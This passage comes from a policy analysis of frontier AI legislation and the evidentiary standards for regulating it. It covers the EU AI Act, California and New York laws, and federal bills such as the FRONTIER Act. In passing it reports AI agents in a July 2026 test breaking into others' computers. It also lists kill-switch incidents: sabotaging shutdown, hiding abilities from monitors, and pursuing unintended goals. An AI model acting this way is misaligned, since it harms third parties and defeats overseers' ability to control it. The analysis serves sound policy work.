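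The law presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. Officials therefore don't have to prove that each model is dangerous, and the developer, which knows the model best, has to rebut the presumption. The Benzene plurality faulted OSHA for adopting a similar presumption on its own authority, but here the legislature wrote it into the law.

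Computing power is easy to measure but only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is, so the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues note that the Commission may consider a model's test results, the size of its training data, and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. An independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that the threshold misses.

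Developers of designated models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The Commission's AI Office supervises them, and its powers come in stages:

1. It can request documents and information.
2. It can evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the panel.
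3. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern".
4. The Commission can restrict a model's sale, or have it withdrawn or recalled, where this is "necessary and appropriate".

The standard in the third stage is close to the one in *Pfizer*, since officials need real evidence but not proof that harm will occur. Oddly, the Act expressly applies that standard to risk reduction but not to withdrawal, the more drastic step. EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect at least as much evidence before a recall. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act scheduled these enforcement powers to begin in August 2026.

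### The laws compared

| Law | Harm defined | Main evidence | Official estimate of costs and benefits | Main duties and powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage in some cases | Expert letters and developers' warnings | No benefit estimate | Safety plans, tests and audits; no release at "unreasonable risk"; court injunctions |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in losses, from one incident | Expert report, developers' tests and staged experiments | State's own costs only | Publish safety plans and test summaries, report incidents; fines up to $1 million |
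| RAISE Act, New York (signed 2025, later amended) | 100 casualties or $1 billion as first passed; California's definition as amended | Largely California's example, for the amended version | No benefit estimate required | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours; fines up to $3 million |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules (2024) | "Systemic risk", with no number | Computing power and tests as signs of capability | None in the 2021 assessment | Evaluate models, reduce risks and report incidents; the Commission can restrict or recall a model |

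## What would have to be shown before the bills in Congress let the government act?

California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to disclose information. Several bills in Congress would also let federal officials shut a model down or examine it before its release, so their drafters had to decide what an official must show first. The most detailed bill is H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026.

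The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets different standards for reporting an incident, approving a developer's safeguards and halting a model. Its definition of catastrophic risk is close to SB 53's, but it also covers help with cyber weapons. Its duties grow with the size of the company:

- Every developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must report safety incidents.
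- Large developers, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit.
- Very large developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also hire a licensed outside verifier.

### Reports that need no victim

A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having facts that support a "reasonable belief" that one had occurred. Loss of control and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) would count even if no one was hurt, whereas under SB 53 they count only if someone dies or is injured.

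The July 2026 break-in would probably have qualified as a loss of control, but the bill doesn't define that term. A developer could argue that it kept control because it could have switched the agents off at any time. After the break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

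### Weighing benefits against a catastrophe

The verifier would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. It would report at least every six months, and within seven days if new information undermined an earlier approval.

This is a cost-benefit test for a single model. A verifier could estimate the risk with a fault tree or an expert panel and put a value on the deaths. For the benefits, it could start from what customers pay, since they presumably value the model at least that much. The model passes if:

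yearly benefit > yearly probability of the event × loss from the event

Suppose a model is worth $20 billion a year to the public. At $14.2 million a life, these are the highest risks it could carry and still pass:

| Deaths in one event | Loss | Highest yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $14.2 billion | Any, if there is at most one event a year |
| 100,000 | $1.42 trillion | 1 in 71 |
| 1 million | $14.2 trillion | 1 in 710 |

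The model would pass even if it had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a million people. That chance is a thousand times the limit the NRC proposed for a large release of radioactivity from a reactor.

The test also compares the model only with having no model. If a $100 million safeguard would halve that 1-in-1,000 risk, it would prevent $7.1 billion in expected losses a year, yet the developer would pass the test without adding it. Applying the test to each added safeguard would fix this, as it does in break-even analysis.

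The bill also doesn't say what to compare the benefits with. If a rival's model is nearly as good, the public would lose little by doing without this one, so counting its full value would overstate the benefit. But as under SB 53, a developer can't excuse its model's risk by pointing to a rival's. Two verifiers could therefore both count all of a model's risk and still reach opposite results, because one counts its full benefit and the other counts only the small benefit it adds over the rival's.

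Measuring the risk is the harder problem. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticized OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law because its severe-risk evaluations and outside audits relied on methods that don't yet exist. The same objection applies to the bill, which has each verifier propose its own methods when it applies for a license. Two verifiers could therefore reach different verdicts on the same model.

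Developers would choose and pay their verifiers, which could bias verifiers in the developers' favor. Reactor owners' risk estimates were far below the NRC's for the same events. The bill provides some protection against this bias, since verifiers must be independent of the AI industry and can lose their licenses if a model they approved turns out to fall short. But verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

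Failing the test would not automatically stop a model. The developer must tell the verifier within 14 days how it will address the problems, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill sets fines for skipping these steps but not for failing the test, though federal regulations could make some corrections mandatory. The test may matter most as a source of information for the government.

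The bill would also make a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security responsible for licensing the verifiers, with 180 days to write the rules. An earlier draft from June would have given the work to the department's existing AI testing center, with $100 million a year and power to pay experts more than the usual federal salary. The July bill dropped the funding and the pay authority, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. An office without money or specialists would have trouble judging whether a verifier's methods work.

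### An emergency order, step by step

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", including one that a developer uses only internally. The process would work like this:

1. **Referral.** A verifier who finds such a risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.
2. **Provisional order.** The Secretary needs only a "preliminary determination". The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close. The order takes effect at once and lasts up to 45 days.
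3. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to ask for one, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
4. **Final order.** The Secretary must make a written finding that gives the facts and reasons. If the department has published methods for judging such risks, it must apply them. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding based on current facts.
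5. **Court review.** A federal district court in Washington can set aside a final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

A developer that waits until the tenth day to ask for a hearing could get its answer on the fortieth day, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The Secretary can't issue another provisional order on the same facts. These limits put pressure on the government to gather evidence quickly, but until the Secretary issues a final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims, not challenges to the evidence.

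The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence". Federal contracting rules require adequate evidence to suspend a contractor, and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief that something has happened. Barring a contractor for years requires a higher standard, a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. If courts borrowed the contracting definition of adequate evidence, the Secretary would not have to show that a catastrophe was likely. But that definition was written for past misconduct, and it fits predictions awkwardly. The bill also doesn't set a higher standard of proof for a final order, even though the Secretary could renew one indefinitely.

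Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could mean up to 10 years in prison. The government could get an injunction to enforce the order without proving irreparable harm, the requirement that stopped the environmental groups in *Winter*.

The bill would also make this process the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would replace a less formal system. Executive Order 14409 lets companies volunteer their models for government testing before release, and in August five Democratic senators complained that the administration's standards for judging those models were opaque, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office.

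### A dangerous model that nobody has misused

Suppose a developer runs a trial like Active Site's on a new model. With the model, 25 percent of novices finish the core steps of making a virus, compared with 5 percent without it. Outside testers get past the model's safeguards in an afternoon. Nobody has tried to hurt anyone with it.

Under the bill, the developer would not have to report a frightening test result as an incident, because nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model, and the model deceived no one. The developer would have to publish the result, but only when it released the model, so officials might learn of the danger on the same day as potential attackers. A verifier would probably learn of it earlier, but only very large developers must have one.

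The verifier could turn to the forecasters who reviewed Active Site's result. They thought a trial like this one would raise the yearly chance of an outbreak killing 100,000 people from 0.2 to 0.7 percent. In dollars, the expected deaths from that increase come to $7.1 billion a year. A model with $20 billion in yearly benefits would therefore pass, while an equally dangerous but less popular model with $5 billion would fail. Economists would defend that result, since people lose more when a popular model is withdrawn, but it would be hard to explain to the victims of an attack.

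The Secretary's power to act would depend on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass casualties or huge losses. Read literally, this requires the risk to be present or impending, but the harm itself could be years away. A released model that helps novices make viruses would therefore qualify if a half-point increase in the yearly risk is "material". The ordinary meaning of "imminent" would be harder to meet, because it suggests that an attack is close and there is no evidence of one here.

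The developer would argue that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless, because every catastrophic risk from a released model would then be present. Under *Loper Bright*, a court would decide that question for itself, but it would probably defer more to the Secretary's scientific judgment about the trial, as the Supreme Court did in *Baltimore Gas*. The text better supports the literal reading, but a cautious Secretary might wait for signs of a plot. Congress could settle the matter by saying whether the harm itself has to be close.

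The Secretary could restrict the model without banning it, because an order can apply to particular users, purposes or safeguards. For example, the Secretary could limit biology questions to approved laboratories until the developer fixed its safeguards. A narrow order is easier to defend than a ban when the evidence is uncertain. But it would do little if the developer had published the model's weights, because it wouldn't bind people who had already downloaded them unless they knew of the order and acted together with the developer.

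### Replacing the state laws

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reports related to catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. States could still enforce their general laws and their rules on how people use AI.

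Pre-emption, in which federal law blocks state laws, has been the main political obstacle to a federal AI law. The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called pre-emption a "non-starter". The July version would pre-empt state laws on fewer subjects, but with no expiry date.

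Replacing SB 53 with the federal bill would probably give governments more evidence, because developers would have to report failures that hurt nobody. It would also have drawbacks. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. California's employee protections might survive, since they don't clearly fall within the three areas, but the bill doesn't settle this.

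The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that the bill would displace named state laws even though its own provisions might not survive court review. If a court struck down the federal duties but left the pre-emption clause in force, developers could end up under neither set of rules.

The bill is also less adaptable than it looks, because the Under Secretary must review the computing threshold every two years but may only raise it. If researchers found that models trained with less computing power could help attackers, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

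### Bills with other triggers

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. It came days after the July break-in, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Under the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), officials must first determine that a "covered incident has occurred". Incidents include:

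- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction
- unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage
- a model hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring system
- a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second requires harm, and its threshold is much lower than the FRONTIER Act's. But all of them require something to have happened. Officials could do nothing about the virus-making model until it was used in an attack, and even then they might have to show that the model's conduct, not the attacker's, caused the deaths.

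Incidents during structured testing don't count either. The break-in happened during a test, so a company could argue that the bill would not have covered it. The government's best answer is that the test stopped being controlled once the agents reached someone else's computers.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has focused on access to models. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a Senate bill from July, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, 21 days before release. Officials would not need evidence that the model is dangerous, and they could not block its release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* contrasts this with Executive Order 14409, which lets companies volunteer a model up to 30 days before release.

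Requiring less evidence for an inspection than for a ban is defensible, since an inspection burdens a developer much less. But the July bill covers models that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a "serious risk" to the country, so officials might have to test a model to find out whether its developer had to submit it for testing.

Warner's later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would have required access 45 days before release. Warner asked the Senate on September 29 to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

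A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced AI systems could not release them without taking part. Hawley called the bill "pretty modest", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. The program would mainly produce evidence that Congress could use to decide whether to require licenses.

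Proposals that exist only in outline, such as the SAFE AI Act, are harder to assess because so much depends on single words like "imminent". In October Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework for addressing "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Anyone who turns it into a bill will have to choose the exact wording.

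Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence, usually understood as AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. Under a ban, officials would have to show that a system was superintelligent or would become so, and no accepted test exists for that. They would not have to show that it was dangerous, because Congress would already have decided that all such systems are.

A ban would need a correspondingly strong justification. If it cost Americans $1 trillion a year in lost benefits, it would break even if it took about 1 in 4,700 off the yearly chance of an event that killed everyone in the country. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at several percent over the next few decades could accept such a ban, provided it worked. It would reduce the risk much less if developers in other countries carried on.

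| Proposal | What officials must show | Must something have gone wrong? | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | An imminent catastrophic risk | No | Suspend or restrict a model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident | Yes, but not always harm | Order a shutdown |
| Warner's July bill | High performance at tasks posing a serious risk | No | Examine the model before release |
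| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | That the system is advanced enough to be covered | No | Test it, and bar release if the developer won't take part |
| Sanders's ban | That the system is or would be superintelligent | No | Prohibit it |

### The accord and the next Congress

On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, President Trump and a group of companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, so the government did not have to show anything, and it gives officials no power to stop a model. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to a December 2026 Reuters report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before the standards are ready.

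The accord's name could also confuse the debate over a ban. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence" but did not change the legal definition. A law against superintelligence would need its own definition.

None of the bills has become law. The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" (statement preserved by Capitol Releases). In September, Representatives Lori Trahan and Don Beyer led a bipartisan group in urging House leaders to act immediately (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Trahan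 proposed revisions to the bill in November.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Cantwell is in line to succeed Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, which would make it easier to get a hearing for proposals like Warner's. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them.

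Pre-emption will probably be the hardest part of any deal. The administration wants to limit state AI laws, while six senators led by Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, have proposed repealing Trump's order against them (Sen. Schatz's office, *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Repeal Trump's AI Moratorium*). By the time the new committees start work, they should know whether the six companies met the accord's deadline for hiring auditors. That will be some of the first evidence of how well voluntary commitments substitute for a law.

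## Which evidentiary standard should frontier AI bills use?

Lawmakers who act early on weak evidence may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people exposed to a serious danger. The second International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". The report recommends no policy, but it explains why evidence about frontier models arrives slowly. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and tests before release often fail to show how it will behave afterwards. Companies also keep much of what they know to themselves. Meanwhile, the best models improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years.

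People have proposed five main answers to the dilemma. Some would demand strong evidence before imposing any costly rule, and others would first make developers produce the evidence. A third group would take precautions without waiting for strong evidence. A fourth would write rules now that bind only if a specified event occurs, and a fifth would make developers prove in advance that their systems are safe or pay for any catastrophe they cause.

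### Strong evidence before costly rules

Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk compared with older computer systems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes him alongside a milder statement from *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, in which seventeen researchers wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before lawmakers adopt "highly committal" policies. That wording leaves much more room than Casado's for less committal measures based on weaker evidence.

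Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make the fullest case for a high standard in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They agree that people will misuse AI. But they think a measure needs a stronger justification the more of these features it has:

- It restricts an activity because of harm that officials expect, with no harm yet demonstrated.
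- It burdens companies for what criminals might do with their products.
- Officials impose it by emergency power or executive order, outside the normal process.

They also doubt that restricting releases would achieve much. Models that anyone can download trail the best ones by a few months at most, so to keep dangerous abilities out of reach for longer, a government would need to license releases and control downloadable models. They expect such demands to grow with each new technology. Their best example of a mistaken restriction is the US government's limits on exports of encryption software. The government also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

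Kapoor and Narayanan would instead invest in resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Better software patching helps against any hacker, and screening DNA orders helps against any would-be poisoner, whether or not they used AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI with electricity and the internet, which some readers took to mean that AI would not matter much. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) correct that impression by calling AI transformative. They expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adapt, so this gives little reassurance about misuse.

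The main objection to demanding strong evidence about an unprecedented harm is that it may mean waiting until the harm occurs. Kapoor and Narayanan can reply that they support transparency, audits and legal protection for outside safety researchers, all of which would produce evidence sooner. Their alternative also has weak points. They admit that governments have done little about resilience. DNA screening is also precautionary and burdens suppliers for what criminals might do, so it has two of the three features they object to. RAND expected even a binding European screening rule to stop only about a third of attacks.

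### Make developers produce the evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding of a model's dangers may justify postponing a ban on its release, but they see it as also a reason to adopt process rules now, because those rules produce the missing knowledge.

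They propose 15 goals for such rules. Governments would set up AI institutes, and developers would register their most advanced systems, assess the risks, admit outside assessors, monitor released models, document their security and shutdown procedures, and report incidents. As of February 2025, the United States had fully met only the goal of having a government institute. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined let courts compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors. They think such comparisons would push companies to match the best practice in the industry.

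One historical argument against requiring proof before regulating draws on tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was too uncertain to justify drastic action. S. J. Green, who had run research at British American Tobacco and helped the company delay regulation, later called a demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". These cases show that an industry can demand proof to delay regulation, but not that everyone who asks for proof is stalling. People who asked for proof about recombinant DNA in 1977 had a much better case.

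The argument from incentives is stronger because it doesn't depend on which fears came true. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, since a company can lose a lawsuit because of an engineer's worried email. A company that investigates its product's risks may therefore end up worse off than one that never looked. Casper and colleagues conclude that voluntary disclosure will be selective, and that a legal duty to document risks works only if outsiders can check the documents. A duty to report only known dangers could even make the problem worse by rewarding companies that know less, so the law has to require testing as well as reporting.

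People who disagree about much else accept some version of this approach. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes reducing uncertainty as arguably the main task of frontier rules for now. Dean Ball later joined the Trump administration's science office. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which sets out points of agreement among AI researchers from around the world, also calls for "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure".

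Critics worry that reporting will gradually lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the reported information persuaded lawmakers, which is the purpose of evidence. Their answer to the complaint about cost is weaker. They say process rules are usually far less burdensome than substantive ones, and that the largest developers have already promised to do many of the things these rules would require. But the volunteers in Active Site's laboratory trial worked for eight weeks, and a law requiring a trial like that before every release would be a process rule that could delay models as much as a licensing system. The burden a rule imposes is therefore a better guide to the evidence it needs than whether it is a process rule or a substantive one.

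A reporting duty also doesn't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model, so when the danger is already present, reports help only if somebody has the power to act on them.

### Precaution where catastrophe is plausible

Tokson imagines government scientists warning that a new technology could do enormous harm, though they cannot say how likely that is. Most researchers in the field agree with them. Tokson thinks it would be absurd to do nothing until the scientists could estimate the probability. Where a technology creates a more than trivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can measure, Tokson would apply maximin, which means choosing the policy with the least bad worst case. On this view, lawmakers should not adopt even a flexible wait-and-see policy. Tokson considered California's SB 1047 a small step in the right direction.

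AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) lists the usual dangers of precaution: it can distort priorities, give cover to protectionism and stifle innovation. The paper recommends rules for particular applications over general ones. Such rules would suit a medical chatbot better than a model that someone might use to plan an attack, since an attacker won't be using a regulated application.

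How serious these objections are depends on the version of precaution. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) sorts the definitions by strength. Under the weak version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The strong version, adopted at a 1998 conference at Wingspread, puts the burden of proof on the people who propose an activity. Under the strongest, which an environmental campaigner put to a Senate committee in 2002, the activity must stop until science shows that the damage "will not occur". No AI developer could meet that test, which demands a certainty that even criminal courts don't require.

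Tokson's position is milder than the word "maximin" suggests, because Tokson allows that regulation would be unjustified if the lost benefits outweighed the harm it prevented. Precaution alone therefore can't determine whether a regulation is justified, and someone still has to decide what loss of benefits a given danger justifies.

### Commitments that wait for a trigger

People who disagree about the probability of a disaster may still agree about what to do if a warning sign appears. Lawmakers can build on that agreement with an if-then commitment, in which they decide today that a stricter duty will begin if a model can do some specified thing or some specified incident occurs. A skeptic who thinks the trigger will never be met expects the commitment to impose no burden, and a worried legislator gets the protection in time without first winning the argument about probability.

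Companies already make such commitments. Bengio's team counted 12 that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, in which companies typically promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover, their thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes a public version for AI systems that do AI research. Analysts would specify which automated research activities could bring severe risks and set thresholds. If developers crossed a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move computing power and staff towards safety research or towards putting existing AI to use.

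The trigger is hard to measure. Kapoor and colleagues report that AI performs very differently on research tasks with easily checked answers than on open-ended ones. In 2026, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced in an open-ended test. Two honest observers could therefore disagree about whether AI had "automated research" if they looked at different kinds of task.

Simpler triggers, such as the computing power used in training, are easier to measure but can miss capable models. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly used too little computing power in training to fall under the bill. They would rather base a law's coverage on a company's size or research spending. They are also doubtful about triggers that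 name dangerous properties directly, such as a tendency to deceive, because researchers don't yet agree on how to measure them. These properties may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect.

Lawmakers could reduce the problem by setting several triggers, any one of which would start the duty. An unreported break-in, an outside test result and a developer's own finding are unlikely to all fail at once. More triggers also mean more false alarms, which do little harm if the duty is an extra audit but a great deal if it is a shutdown.

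### Putting the burden on developers

Drug companies must show regulators that a new medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it, so nobody has to prove that it is dangerous to keep it off the market. Some people would apply the same rule to frontier models, which would let a legislature act without knowing how dangerous any particular model is.

A developer could try to meet this burden with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers in older industries can often support such arguments with numbers, but Bengio's team notes that computer scientists cannot yet give strong, measurable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behavior. A regulator that insisted on such assurances would therefore have to reject every capable model, and a more lenient one would accept persuasive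 writing in their place. Drug regulators avoid this problem because a medicine can be tested in trials for its intended use, while a general-purpose model has no single use to test.

Under strict liability, a developer pays after the event for harm its model causes, even if it took every reasonable precaution. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that has long warned about AI, proposes this standard in its model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The bill would cover an event or a twelve-month period with a significant disruption of critical infrastructure or at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. A developer that published its weights would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving altered versions. The institute argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence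 is inside the company's laboratories.

This approach requires very little evidence from the legislature. Developers never pay if the danger is imaginary, but a real danger gives them a reason to use their private knowledge of their models, which no regulator can match. Victims would still have to show that the model caused the harm, which could be hard after an attack carried out mostly by people.

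Liability fails for the largest harms because no company could pay for them. Economists call a company that can't pay for the harm it causes judgment-proof. Suppose a developer could pay at most $100 billion. An event that killed a million people would be a $14.2 trillion loss, so the company would pay less than 1 percent of it. If the event had a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected annual loss would be $14.2 billion for the public but only $100 million for the company.

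In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, proposes compulsory insurance to counter this. Trout thinks an insurer would inspect developers, set conditions and charge more for riskier behavior. The policy would cover only catastrophic risks, ideally through a specialized insurer that the developers owned jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Insurance would raise the amount victims could collect, but probably not to trillions, since insurers in the 1950s could cover less than 1 percent of the estimated damage from a worst-case reactor accident. Insurers would probably contribute most through inspections.

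### Weighing a needless rule against a missed catastrophe

Each of the five answers guards against one mistake more than the other. A government can restrict something harmless, or it can permit something that turns out to be disastrous. Statisticians call these type I and type II errors. Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, shows that the choice between restricting, permitting and waiting depends on how their expected costs compare:

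cost ratio = (chance it is harmless × cost of restricting it needlessly) / (chance it is harmful × cost of wrongly permitting it)

The decision depends on the ratio of the extra loss from wrongly restricting to the extra loss from wrongly permitting, each compared with the right decision. If the ratio is low enough, the government should restrict at once, because no likely study would change the answer. If it is high enough, the government should permit at once for the same reason. In between, it should wait for more evidence and decide based on that.

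The width of that middle range depends on how well current tests distinguish harmful technologies from harmless ones. The table applies Kaivanto's model, assuming that waiting is pointless once a new study has at most a 1 percent chance of changing the decision. The first column shows how often a test would rank a dangerous AI model above a harmless one. A coin toss would do so 50 percent of the time.

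| Quality of the test | Restrict now if the ratio is below | Permit now if the ratio is above |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 76% | 0.06 | 17 |
| 92% | 0.001 | 775 |

In this model, poor evidence is a reason to decide now rather than wait. If the tests are little better than chance, officials will learn almost nothing from another study and should decide based on the consequences they expect. Waiting is worthwhile when good tests exist or are on the way, so a legislature that prefers to wait on frontier AI has a reason to fund or require better tests.

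The model also helps explain why the debate is so polarized. To someone who doesn't trust AI safety research at all, the tests are no more informative than a coin toss, and the middle range disappears. One such person might think a ban is overdue while another wants no rules, and the same study would change neither person's mind.

Kaivanto acknowledges that interest groups will dispute every number in the ratio, and that the arithmetic breaks down if someone treats either error as infinitely bad, as the strongest versions of precaution and of its pro-innovation rival both do. Kaivanto also thinks the method suits specific applications of AI better than general-purpose models, because nobody can list everything people might do with a general-purpose model. A law that names a few catastrophic harms shortens that list, but the losses from restricting a model are still spread over all its uses.

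### Proof that rises with the cost of the measure

The ratio differs by measure as well as by danger, since a needless reporting duty costs far less than a needless ban. This is the basis for a graded standard, in which the required proof rises with the cost of the measure and the difficulty of undoing it. The seventeen researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, and Casper and colleagues all accept some form of this standard, although they would put particular duties at different points on the scale. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from the economics blog Noahpinion, applies the same idea at the low-cost end of the scale. Its test is whether a measure has low costs or clear benefits even if the feared risk proves unlikely.

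An invented case shows how large the differences can be. Suppose a model is worth $20 billion a year to the public. It may be harmless, but if it is dangerous, it carries a 1 percent chance each year of an event that kills a million people, an expected loss of $142 billion. A measure is worth its cost if:

chance that the model is dangerous > cost of the measure / loss it would prevent if the model is dangerous

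| Measure | Yearly cost | Share of the danger removed | Model must be this likely to be dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | $5 million | 1% | 0.4% |
| Outside audits | $50 million | 5% | 0.7% |
| Approval before release, with a three-month delay | $5 billion | 30% | 12% |
| Halting the model | $20 billion | 100% | 14% |

On these figures, an order to halt needs about 40 times as much confidence as a duty to report. But the 14 percent needed for a halt is still far below "more likely than not", so a court that required proof that the model was probably dangerous would block worthwhile halts.

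A halt may warrant a higher bar than the arithmetic implies, because the order falls on one company, an official could use it to favor a rival, and it may suppress speech. A halt may also remove much less of the danger than the table assumes. If an equally capable model were available for download, halting this one might remove only a tenth of the danger, or $14.2 billion, which is less than the $20 billion cost. The halt would then not be justified even if everyone knew the model was dangerous.

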